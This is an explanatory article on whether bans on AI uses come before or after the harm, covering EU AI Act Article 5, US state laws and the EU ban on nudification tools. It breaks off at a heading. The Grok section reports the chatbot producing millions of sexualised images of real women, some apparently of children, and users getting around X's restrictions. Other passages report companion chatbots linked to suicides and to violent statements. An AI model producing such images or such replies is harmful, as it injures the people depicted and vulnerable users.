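# Banning AI uses before or after the harm, and who forecasts the next one

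## What separates a ban made after a harm from one made before it?

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) sets conditions, such as requiring developers to test a system, keep records of how it works, or tell people that they are talking to a machine. A ban forbids a system, or a way of using one, outright. The best-known list of bans is Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulation the European Union adopted in 2024. It forbids practices such as scoring citizens by their behaviour and, since 2 December 2026, certain AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent.

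Most bans on particular uses have followed a widely reported harm, while attempts to ban a dangerous capability in advance have mostly stalled. Lawmakers may have failed to foresee these harms, or they may have been warned and failed to act. Better forecasting helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

A *reactive ban* is one that lawmakers adopt after the harm it addresses has occurred and become publicly known. An *anticipatory ban* is one that they adopt before the harm has occurred. A ban on a harm that has occurred but that nobody has reported fits neither definition, though the lawmakers who adopt it will believe that they are acting in advance. The label depends on the date of adoption, because a law can start to apply well after it passes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added the ban on intimate images to Article 5, dates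 from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its new bans became applicable only on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

The AI Act sorts AI into four risk categories, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The first, unacceptable risk, covers the practices prohibited by Article 5. High-risk systems, many of which are listed by use case in Annex III, may enter the market only if they meet mandatory requirements. Systems in the third category have transparency obligations, and those with minimal or no risk have no specific obligations. The Commission can amend the use cases in Annex III by itself, within limits, but changing Article 5 requires new legislation.

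### Uses and capabilities

Bans also differ in what they forbid. A *use ban* prohibits applying AI to a stated purpose, while a *capability ban* prohibits building or releasing a system that can do a stated thing, whatever its purpose. An authority enforcing a use ban has to establish what somebody was doing with a system, whereas one enforcing a capability ban has to establish what the system can do, which testers can in principle find out before anyone is harmed. Either type can be made before or after a harm, so there are four kinds of ban.

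The ban on social scoring is the usual example of an anticipatory ban. *Balancing risk and social good* (Vági, 2025) summarises the original Article 5 as forbidding AI practices that rate people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that can lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Whether a ban came before or after the harm can depend on whose harm one counts. This one is anticipatory only if one looks for the harm inside the Union, since local governments in China had already run schemes for rating residents.

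One provision of the 2026 omnibus contains both a use ban and a capability ban. Both are reactive, because the provision targets *nudification tools*, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and such tools had victims long before 2026. People who use a system break the rule only if they use it to make such images, so for them it is a use ban. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule, whatever it intended, if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This second test is a qualified capability ban, because a company can keep a capable system on the market if its safeguards are adequate.

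The best-known example of an anticipatory capability ban is California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Among other things, it would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024; Vági reports concerns about the industry's competitiveness and a wish for more flexible solutions.

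A few words can change a ban from one kind to another. During the Commission's review of Article 5, one member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems *intended* to develop or distribute malware. The Commission flagged the idea for monitoring but did not take it up. That wording defines the ban by a system's purpose, whereas a ban on every system *able* to write malware would have covered a large share of ordinary coding assistants.

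### What happened and what prompted the law

Whether a ban comes before or after a harm is separate from what prompted lawmakers to pass it, though discussions of AI law often conflate the two. Suppose a parliament learns that the police have misused face recognition and, in the uproar, also bans it in schools, where it has not yet been installed. The school ban is anticipatory even though a scandal prompted it. A ban can also follow a harm without any scandal, when a routine review finds a harm that has gone on unnoticed for years. The AI Act provides for such reviews by requiring the Commission to assess every year whether Article 5 needs to change.

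In the AI Act's history, events prompted rules aimed largely at future harms, though these were duties on developers and not bans. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts how ChatGPT's popularity surprised the Union's legislators and set off a debate on whether general-purpose AI needed its own laws. A product's success prompted the resulting rules, and many of the harms they address, such as large-scale cyberattacks, were still largely prospective.

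Sometimes a ban gets enough votes only after a scandal, even though its drafters had the idea years earlier. In such cases, they foresaw the harm, but too few lawmakers were willing to act. Counting the bans that followed scandals therefore overstates how often lawmakers fail to look ahead.

The academic terms do not settle the distinction, because scholars apply them to different things. Gstrein and colleagues call the AI Act a shift from "reactive to proactive" governance, referring to a whole framework of definitions and duties that apply before a product does damage. Vági calls the Act's list of bans only partially preventive, because the Act gives no criteria for selecting them and the list does not cover a seriously harmful system that matches none of its entries. The Commission's own report partly supports this criticism. The Act sets out criteria for adding to the high-risk list,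 but the Commission had to infer criteria for the bans in Article 5 from the rationale of the legislation.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A ban can be called reactive only if the harm is known to have occurred, and the organisations that record AI harms use different criteria for deciding that. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its definitions in May 2024 and reproduces them in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An *AI incident* is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage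 to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, uses "incident" more broadly, to include alleged "near harm" as well as alleged harm. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), say a near harm exists when an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard was built in. A concern with no qualifying event behind it is classed separately as an "issue".

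The robot that the worker stopped is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but it offers this only as a working definition and reports no consensus on one as of July 2025. The choice of definition affects how a ban is classed. A legislature that acts after a run of near misses, but before anyone is hurt, adopts an anticipatory ban, even though one archive may already hold a dozen such "incidents". Both collections also depend on what becomes public. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports, and the AI Incident Database records allegations without ruling on each of them, so a thin record is weak evidence that a harm has not begun.

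### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why acting early and acting late both go wrong. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them, or know that they are coming, while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that these conditions rarely hold together. In the early years people can still change a technology, but they know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

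In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design or use, but no one could have predicted air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were plain, but the car was hard to change because other technologies had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. It is extreme for AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, because the copies cannot be recalled even if a later ban forbids their use.

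Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Better prediction, in Collingridge's view, did not offer a way out. Croy objects that following Collingridge's advice takes the foresight it is supposed to replace. Making a decision easier to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be pollution to monitor. Croy concludes that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its makers could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the car's.

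Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the arguments around it. One argument they consider neglected bears directly on bans. The knowledge that prevents a big mistake may be about a class of similar decisions, and a government can have that knowledge before it knows how the particular technology will work in practice. For example, a lawmaker who had seen harassers use earlier photo-editing software knew something about nudification tools before the first one appeared.

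The dilemma excuses late action only where the harm really was unknown early on, and evidence suggests that it often wasn't. The European Environment Agency reviewed past environmental and health hazards and found that in many cases adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action. The right decision-makers either did not get the information early enough or discounted it. These cases don't prove anything about AI, but they show that a late ban is weak evidence that nobody foresaw the harm.

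### Two ways to be wrong

A government can ban a technology too late, after people have suffered a harm that an earlier law would have prevented. It can also ban one that would have proved harmless, and lose whatever good it would have done. Such a ban rests on a *false alarm*, a prediction of a harm that did not occur or that occurred on a much smaller scale than predicted. How to weigh the two errors depends on the size of each loss, its probability and how easily a government can reverse the ban.

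Late bans and needless bans also leave different evidence. A late ban has victims, who can testify, sue and appear in databases. A needless ban tends to prevent anyone from learning that it was needless. If lawmakers forbid a practice and the harm never occurs, the ban may have prevented it, or there may never have been anything to prevent, and observers see the same result either way. Any history of AI bans will therefore find late bans more easily than needless ones, so comparing their numbers reveals little about which error governments make more often.

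### Why past harms look foreseeable

Evidence on late bans is distorted by *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge that a known outcome was always likely. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) describes it as the gap between the probability people assign to an outcome after learning of it and the one they assign without that knowledge. People also overrate how well decision-makers at the time could have foreseen the outcome.

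Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested the effect of hindsight on a decision much like a regulator's. In the study, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a recorded hearing on whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator through the winter as a precaution against floods. One group heard it as a planning meeting, before anything had happened. The others heard parallel evidence as a trial, held after the city had gone without an operator, debris had lodged under the bridge, and a flood had damaged a bakery. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24 percent of those at the planning meeting would have hired the operator, while 56.9 percent of those at the trial held that the city should have done so. The judge also told some of the trial participants to beware of hindsight and consider other ways events could have gone, but this instruction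 made no significant difference.

This was a small sample of students, and the wider evidence is more mixed than the effect's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's founding experiment, published in 1975. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite findings of the same bias among surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters, and Salmen and colleagues reproduced it in two designs within one study. Their participants also gave lower estimates when they received foresight instructions after hindsight ones, so people may be able to set a known outcome aside to some degree. The evidence seems fairly secure on the direction of the effect but not on its size in any given case.

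Participants in the planning meeting in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment knew that the city's disaster commission had warned that the new bridge created some possibility of flooding. After hearing the evidence, three quarters of them judged the risk too small to justify paying for a precaution. So an old warning does not by itself show that a legislature was negligent. A researcher who already knows which AI harm occurred can search the archives for people who predicted it, and will probably find some, without coming across the equally confident warnings of harms that never came. It is fairer to ask what the forecasters said at the time, how likely they thought the harm was, who received their warning, and what else they were predicting.

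## How have lists of banned AI uses grown?

In April 2021, three years before the AI Act passed, the European Commission published its reasons for the first list of bans in Article 5 and for rejecting several others. The list has since grown from four practices to ten. In 2021, the Commission described at least three of the six additions as risky but chose not to ban them.

### The first four bans

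The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) would have banned four practices. Companies could not supply a system that used subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, to distort somebody's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Nor could they supply one that exploited a vulnerable group's age or disability to do the same. Public authorities could not use social scoring if it led them to treat people badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justified. The police could not use *real-time remote biometric identification*, which recognises passers-by from their faces, gait or voices, in public places.

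The ban on police use had wide exceptions. Officers could still use the technology to search for missing children and other victims, respond to threats such as a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in 32 types of offence if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

The European Commission wanted the law to intervene without waiting for harm, wherever concern was already justified or could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future". Its evidence for the four bans, set out in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), varied a great deal. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was generally scarce, partly because nobody had a system for monitoring such harm.

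Live face recognition had the best-documented problems. Operators had installed it at a railway station in Madrid, and data protection authorities had stopped its use in schools. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London had ruled a South Wales Police programme unlawful because it was unclear who might be put on the watch list or where the police might deploy the cameras. The ban followed these cases and so was reactive, although the proposal justifies it in general terms, on the grounds that the technology affects privacy and creates a feeling of constant surveillance.

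The Commission had almost no evidence of subliminal manipulation. It wrote that companies could design toys and voice assistants to influence people below the level of awareness, and cited responses to a 2016 White House consultation and two magazine articles about voice assistants. Its evidence on children was a little better because it included an experiment, published in *Science Robotics* in 2018, in which children gave way to peer pressure from a group of robots and adults did not. But the Commission didn't name anyone harmed by such a product. The ban rested on its forecast that this kind of misuse would grow as AI spread.

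The ban on social scoring is harder to classify. The Commission's own expert group on AI had recommended a ban in June 2019, and the Commission cited the Chinese government's 2014 plan for a social credit system. The same footnote also cites two European systems. In one, the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to identify children at risk by giving families points for things like unemployment and missed medical appointments. In the other, SyRI, Dutch authorities combined personal data from many agencies to flag people who might commit welfare fraud, until a court in The Hague ruled against it in February 2020. Neither gave every citizen a general score. The ban was therefore anticipatory for a nationwide scheme, which no European government had, but reactive for the narrower scoring that Danish and Dutch authorities had tried.

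### Bans that the Commission rejected

More than 60 non-governmental organisations had called in an open letter for a longer list, including bans on predictive policing, on individual risk assessments in criminal justice, and on AI in border control and the allocation of social security benefits. The European Commission rejected these bans. It argued that rules on accuracy, discrimination, transparency and human oversight would deal with the problems, and that systems that met those rules might help agencies direct scarce money to the people who needed it, and might even reduce the bias in human decisions. It also decided against banning exploitative profiling of voters and consumers, which it thought data protection law, consumer law and its proposed Digital Services Act already covered.

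The Commission rejected these bans even though it had examples of the uses they would cover. It listed predictive policing systems in Germany, Italy and Spain, and described ProKid, a discontinued Dutch tool that estimated children's risk of reoffending partly from their postal codes, which often reveal ethnic origin. On emotion recognition, it mentioned iBorderCtrl, a research project at the borders of Greece, Hungary and Latvia that tested whether software could tell if travellers were lying. The Commission had serious doubts about the science behind such systems and warned that they could breach privacy, but for most uses of emotion recognition it proposed only that operators tell people about the system.

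The 2021 list included the ban with the weakest evidence, on subliminal AI, but left out practices with named systems and known complaints. One likely reason is that an anticipatory ban is easiest to pass when nobody has anything to lose by it yet. Hardly anyone in Europe would have admitted to relying on subliminal AI, whereas police forces in several countries used predictive tools and wanted to keep them.

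The Commission addressed the warnings about policing by putting predictive policing on its high-risk list, a weaker remedy than a ban. Whether this counts as a failure to act depends on how well the high-risk rules would have worked, which nobody could know in 2021.

### What the Parliament added

Some of the early pressure for a longer list came from the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended further bans in June 2021, two months after the proposal. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, followed in September. None of the three could legislate, as García Majado recounts in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament decided the text. The Council did not propose banning any new practice, but its compromise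 text of November 2021 extended the ban on social scoring to private companies.

The Parliament took until 2023. Two of its committees backed a much longer list that May, by 84 votes to 7 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release. The full chamber adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of that position, lists four practices that the Commission had not proposed to ban:

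- *biometric categorisation*, which means using people's bodily features to sort them by sensitive characteristics such as race or religion
- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour
- emotion recognition by the police and border guards, at work and in schools
- scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases.

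The Parliament also wanted to remove every exception to the ban on live face recognition in public, and to forbid most face recognition on recorded footage. The new bans mostly concerned surveillance technology that had been on sale for years, and had little to do with ChatGPT's sudden popularity that winter.

Members gave their reasons in recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Their fullest argument in the amendments, published on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, is for the ban on emotion recognition. They argued that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that no facial movement reliably goes with a single emotion, and that a system that works in one context may not work in another. They cited discrimination and the presumption of innocence as reasons to ban predictive policing, and the feeling of mass surveillance as a reason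 to ban scraping. They mentioned no particular scandal. Nearly all of these reasons were available in 2021, and the Commission had given several of them itself.

Negotiation with the governments then narrowed most of the additions. In the 2024 Act, the ban on crime prediction covers only systems that assess an individual solely from a profile or from personality traits. García Majado thinks this was to be expected, because several member states already used predictive tools. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and schools. Police kept their exceptions for live face recognition, and negotiators dropped the proposed ban on analysing recorded footage. The ban on face scraping remained largely unchanged.

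Other changes broadened the original four bans. The ban on manipulation grew to cover deceptive techniques that people can perceive but cannot resist, such as using a chatbot to talk them into revealing their passwords. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people grew to include those made vulnerable by poverty or their social situation.

García Majado finds some of the resulting boundaries hard to justify. The Act bans software that reads emotions at work but not at borders. If such software is unreliable, it is unreliable in both places, and the imbalance of power is even greater at a border than between an employee and a manager. The Act also restricts live face recognition only when its purpose is law enforcement, although private operators can create the same feeling of being watched. Both limits seem to reflect what the governments would accept, not a difference in the evidence of harm.

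The 2024 Act's bans on eight practices have applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities could enforce them from August of that year, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written a year after the bans began to apply, found that no authority had announced any action under them. Companies may have complied, few may have been doing these things in Europe, or the new authorities may not have been ready. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the 2026 omnibus added two more bans, one on intimate images made without consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

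### The events behind the bans

Accounts of Article 5 often link each ban to a scandal. The table lists the scandal usually named for each ban next to what the Commission cited in 2021 or the Parliament cited in 2023.

| Prohibited practice | Stage at which it entered | Usual precursor | What the Commission or Parliament cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Commission, 2021; later broader | None | Articles on voice assistants; responses to a US consultation |
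| Exploiting vulnerable people | Commission, 2021; later broader | Talking toys | Research on children, robots and chatbots |
| Social scoring | Commission, 2021; later extended to private bodies | China's social credit system | China's 2014 plan, Gladsaxe and SyRI |
| Predicting individual crime | Parliament, 2023; narrower in the Act | Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Discrimination; the Commission had listed police tools |
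| Face scraping | Parliament, 2023 | Clearview AI | Mass surveillance; Clearview only in a headline |
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Parliament, 2023; narrower in the Act | iBorderCtrl | Weak science; the Commission had cited iBorderCtrl |
| Biometric categorisation | Parliament, 2023; narrower in the Act | None | Discrimination and human dignity |
| Live face recognition by police | Commission, 2021 | Police trials | The South Wales judgment and decisions on schools |
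| Intimate images without consent | Omnibus, 2026 | Nudification tools, including Grok | In 2021, only a duty to label deepfakes |
| Child sexual abuse material | Omnibus, 2026 | Nudification tools, including Grok | In 2021, only a duty to label deepfakes |

The last column needs some caution. Recitals usually give general reasons, so an event's absence from them is weak evidence that it had no influence. The Commission's footnotes are more informative because an official had to choose each example. If a precursor appears in neither, the claim that it caused the ban needs other evidence.

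Some evidence links the EU's ban on scraping face images to Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. *The New York Times* revealed this in January 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025), a campaign group's guide to the bans, gives Clearview as an example of what the scraping ban forbids. But the Commission's proposal, made fifteen months after the revelation, did not include that ban. The Commission's discussion of face recognition named Clearview only in the headline of a news story, which it cited for Germany's plans to put cameras in railway stations. Stronger evidence comes from a resolution on AI in criminal law that the Parliament passed in October 2021. It named Clearview and called for a ban on police use of private face databases, so members who voted for the scraping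 ban in 2023 had already objected to the company on the record.

The ban began to apply just over five years after the newspaper report. Existing law gave people in Europe some protection in the meantime, and data protection authorities used it to fine Clearview, including €20 million in Italy in 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum says existing law also offered some protection against several of the prohibited practices. The gap before an AI ban can therefore be longer than the time a harm went unregulated, though a fine does little against a foreign company that refuses to pay it.

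The link to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much weaker. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. It chose whom to check partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the European Commission's proposal. AlgorithmWatch mentions the scandal in its introduction to the bans, and it must have been on many legislators' minds. But when the Commission discussed discrimination in welfare, it cited SyRI and the profiling of unemployed people in Denmark, Poland and Austria.

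The final ban would probably not have stopped the tax authority. The Parliament's version covered administrative offences and mentioned systems for predicting fraud, which comes close to describing the Dutch case. The final text covers only the risk that somebody will commit a criminal offence. Systems for deciding on public benefits count as high-risk, so an authority may still use them. The ban on emotion recognition likewise does not apply at borders, where the best-known European trial took place.

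China's social credit system is the precursor with the clearest place in the official record, and the one Western accounts most often get wrong. China has local rating schemes, but specialists in Chinese law, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale, have argued for years that it has no single national score. Most of what goes by the name consists of blacklists for things like unpaid court debts and records of companies' compliance, and much of it involves little AI. The European ban thus responded in part to a system that China had not built. It may still be a good ban, since narrower versions existed in Europe and a government with enough data could go further.

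### Bans in the United States

American cities, states and federal agencies have mostly dealt with one use at a time, which makes it easier to find the event behind each measure. *Regulatory lag* is the time between the first documented harm or warning and the date a ban applies. In the table, the lag runs from the event most closely associated with each measure, but in several cases it would be much longer if counted from an earlier warning.

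| Measure | Starting event | Date it applied | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's limit on facial recognition | Test of Amazon's software, July 2018 | Summer 2019 | About 1 year |
| Federal ruling on AI-voiced robocalls | Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 days |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, October 2024 | August 2025 | 9 months |
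| New York's law on companion chatbots | The same lawsuit | 5 November 2025 | 12 months |
| California's law on companion chatbots | The same lawsuit | 1 January 2026 | 14 months |
| Texas's AI law | None for its ban on social scoring | 1 January 2026 | Not measurable |

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, even though there was no local victim. The police had tested the technology but said that they no longer used it. Supporters of the ban relied on research, including a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that one commercial program misjudged the sex of about a third of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them, but the American Civil Liberties Union then tested identification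 by running photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots.

San Francisco's facial recognition ban does not fit the reactive pattern. The supervisors believed they were acting before the harm occurred, and they forecast it correctly, but it had already begun in another state without anyone outside the case knowing. Nijeer Parks had gone to jail in New Jersey after a false match in early 2019, some months before the San Francisco vote, but his case became public only at the end of 2020. The first wrongful arrest from a false match to become widely known was Robert Williams's in Detroit, which took place in January 2020 and reached the press that June.

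The drafters overlooked the fact that city employees carried iPhones that unlocked by recognising their owners' faces. The ordinance therefore made ordinary phones a legal problem, and the board had to amend it before the end of the year. The mistake was easy to correct, but lawmakers make such mistakes more easily when they have few real cases to work from.

The robocall ruling is at the other extreme. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in it. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them, with a few exceptions.

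The FCC could move quickly because it only had to interpret a restriction Congress had written 33 years earlier. It had also begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. Criminals were already using cloned voices to persuade people that a relative was in trouble and needed money, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had warned about this in March 2023. The lag from that warning to the ruling was nearly eleven months. The fake Biden call therefore explains the timing of the ruling better than the reason for it.

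Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, followed the deaths of users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the case made national news. In May 2025, New York passed a law that bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and requires them to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, imposes similar duties and adds protections for children. By then the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

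These laws are reactive, and a warning came before the American cases. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had talked for weeks with a chatbot about climate change. Measured from that report, New York's lag is more than two and a half years. An American legislator could reasonably have missed the report, which concerned an adult in another country, but it described much the same sequence of events eleven months before Setzer died.

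Both laws attach conditions to a product that stays on the market. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. This capability ban came after well-publicised deaths, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it was too broad and could end up keeping children from using such tools altogether.

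Illinois did ban AI therapy outright in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for some supporting tasks. No single case in Illinois led to the law. Early in 2025 the American Psychological Association had warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that posed as therapists, citing lawsuits over two teenagers, including Setzer. In an older case, the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after the chatbot gave dieting advice to people seeking help with an eating disorder. Measured from Tessa, the lag between harm and ban is a little over two years.

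A reactive ban, one that follows real injuries, can still be too broad. The Illinois ban reaches well beyond the harm that prompted it. Most of the complaints were about general chatbots playing a therapist, but the law also forbids programs that clinicians have designed and tested for therapy. In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial in which one such program reduced symptoms of depression, compared with people on a waiting list. This is only one trial, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

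Texas's law, signed in June 2025, is the clearest exception to the reactive pattern. It forbids government agencies from giving people social scores, in wording close to Article 5, and restricts their use of AI to identify people from images gathered on the internet without their consent. No scandal over social scoring in Texas preceded the ban. Legislators seem to have taken the idea from Europe, which had taken it partly from reports about China. A legislature that copies a list can ban a use before it causes harm without making its own forecast, but it can also copy other people's mistakes about what happened elsewhere.

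Local cases did precede other parts of the Texas law. In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI, alleging among other things that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that it could understand why children kill their parents. The law now bars anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, self-harm or violence. The ban would probably not cover the conduct the families described, because a company whose chatbot says such things through careless design does not intend to encourage harm.

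## Why did the ban on nudification tools take so long?

In June 2019, anyone with $50 could buy a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. The European Union's ban on such tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, nearly seven and a half years later. In between, researchers counted the images, newspapers reported on the victims, and a city sued websites that offered the tools. The case is a good test of whether legislators lacked warnings or failed to act on them.

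### From DeepNude to the courts

The program, DeepNude, needed only one picture and no technical skill. Earlier *deepfakes*, realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI, had taken more work. Users of the forum Reddit had been putting actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers since late 2017, but this required many pictures of each victim. The news site Motherboard wrote about DeepNude on 26 June 2019, and its anonymous developer withdrew it the next day, saying people were too likely to misuse it. But buyers already had copies, and other programmers soon posted their own versions online.

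That October Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, published the first widely cited count. It found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 84 percent more than in December 2018, and classed 96 percent of them as pornography made without consent. Everyone shown in the pornographic videos was a woman. Deeptrace had a product to sell, and it could count only the videos it found in public, which left out still images like those DeepNude made. The 96 percent is pornography's share of deepfake videos, not a measure of how many victims there were. Still, legislators could see from the count that people were mostly using the technology to make pornography without consent.

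A year later the same company, by then called Sensity, found a free bot on the messaging service Telegram that did much the same as DeepNude. By the end of July 2020, its users had publicly shared fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women, and some of the victims looked under age. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, included a duty to label deepfakes but no ban on tools for making them.

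The harm then reached schools. In September 2023 families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app called ClothOff to make nude pictures of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11. A court later put 15 of the children responsible on probation. When the families discovered the pictures, negotiators were still working on Article 5, and they did not finish until December. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered ClothOff's operator to stop processing Italians' data.

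### The images made with Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X let users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot built by his company xAI. Users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to show the women in a bikini or less, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) repeats the most quoted estimate, that Grok made 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh based this figure on Grok's public posts over a single day in early January. At that rate Grok would have made about 1.8 million such images in eleven days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that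 it made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

Two to three million images is thus a reasonable estimate for the worst period, but not all of them were necessarily illegal. The estimates include images of women in swimwear, and the campaign group did not check whether the people shown had consented.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Ireland's data protection authority opened another in February under privacy law. X limited the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that users still found ways around the restrictions.

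The Digital Services Act already required X to forecast this harm. Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that very large platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before they release it, and they think X more than likely made no such assessment in good faith. But the Act applies to platforms, so it could do little about a website that made the images and left its customers to share them elsewhere.

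### How the ban became law

On 19 November 2025, about five weeks before the Grok episode, the Commission had proposed the omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its rules. The proposal left Article 5 unchanged. In mid-January, members of the European Parliament from the left to the centre-right called for a ban on nudification apps. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that police investigations "after the damage is done" could not prevent crimes on this scale (quoted by the identity-verification company Sumsub, 2026). The Commission said only that it was "looking into the matter", according to a Politico report relayed by BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

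By the end of March the European Parliament and the Council had both proposed amendments to add a ban to the omnibus, and on 7 May they agreed on one. The Parliament approved the omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, so the abstentions are weak evidence about support for the ban. The Council approved the omnibus on 29 June, and the regulation followed on 8 July, giving companies a transition period until December.

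The legislators also had a deadline for finishing the omnibus, because they wanted it to postpone rules for high-risk systems that were due to start on 2 August 2026. The ban moved quickly partly because they had attached it to this bill.

### What the ban covers

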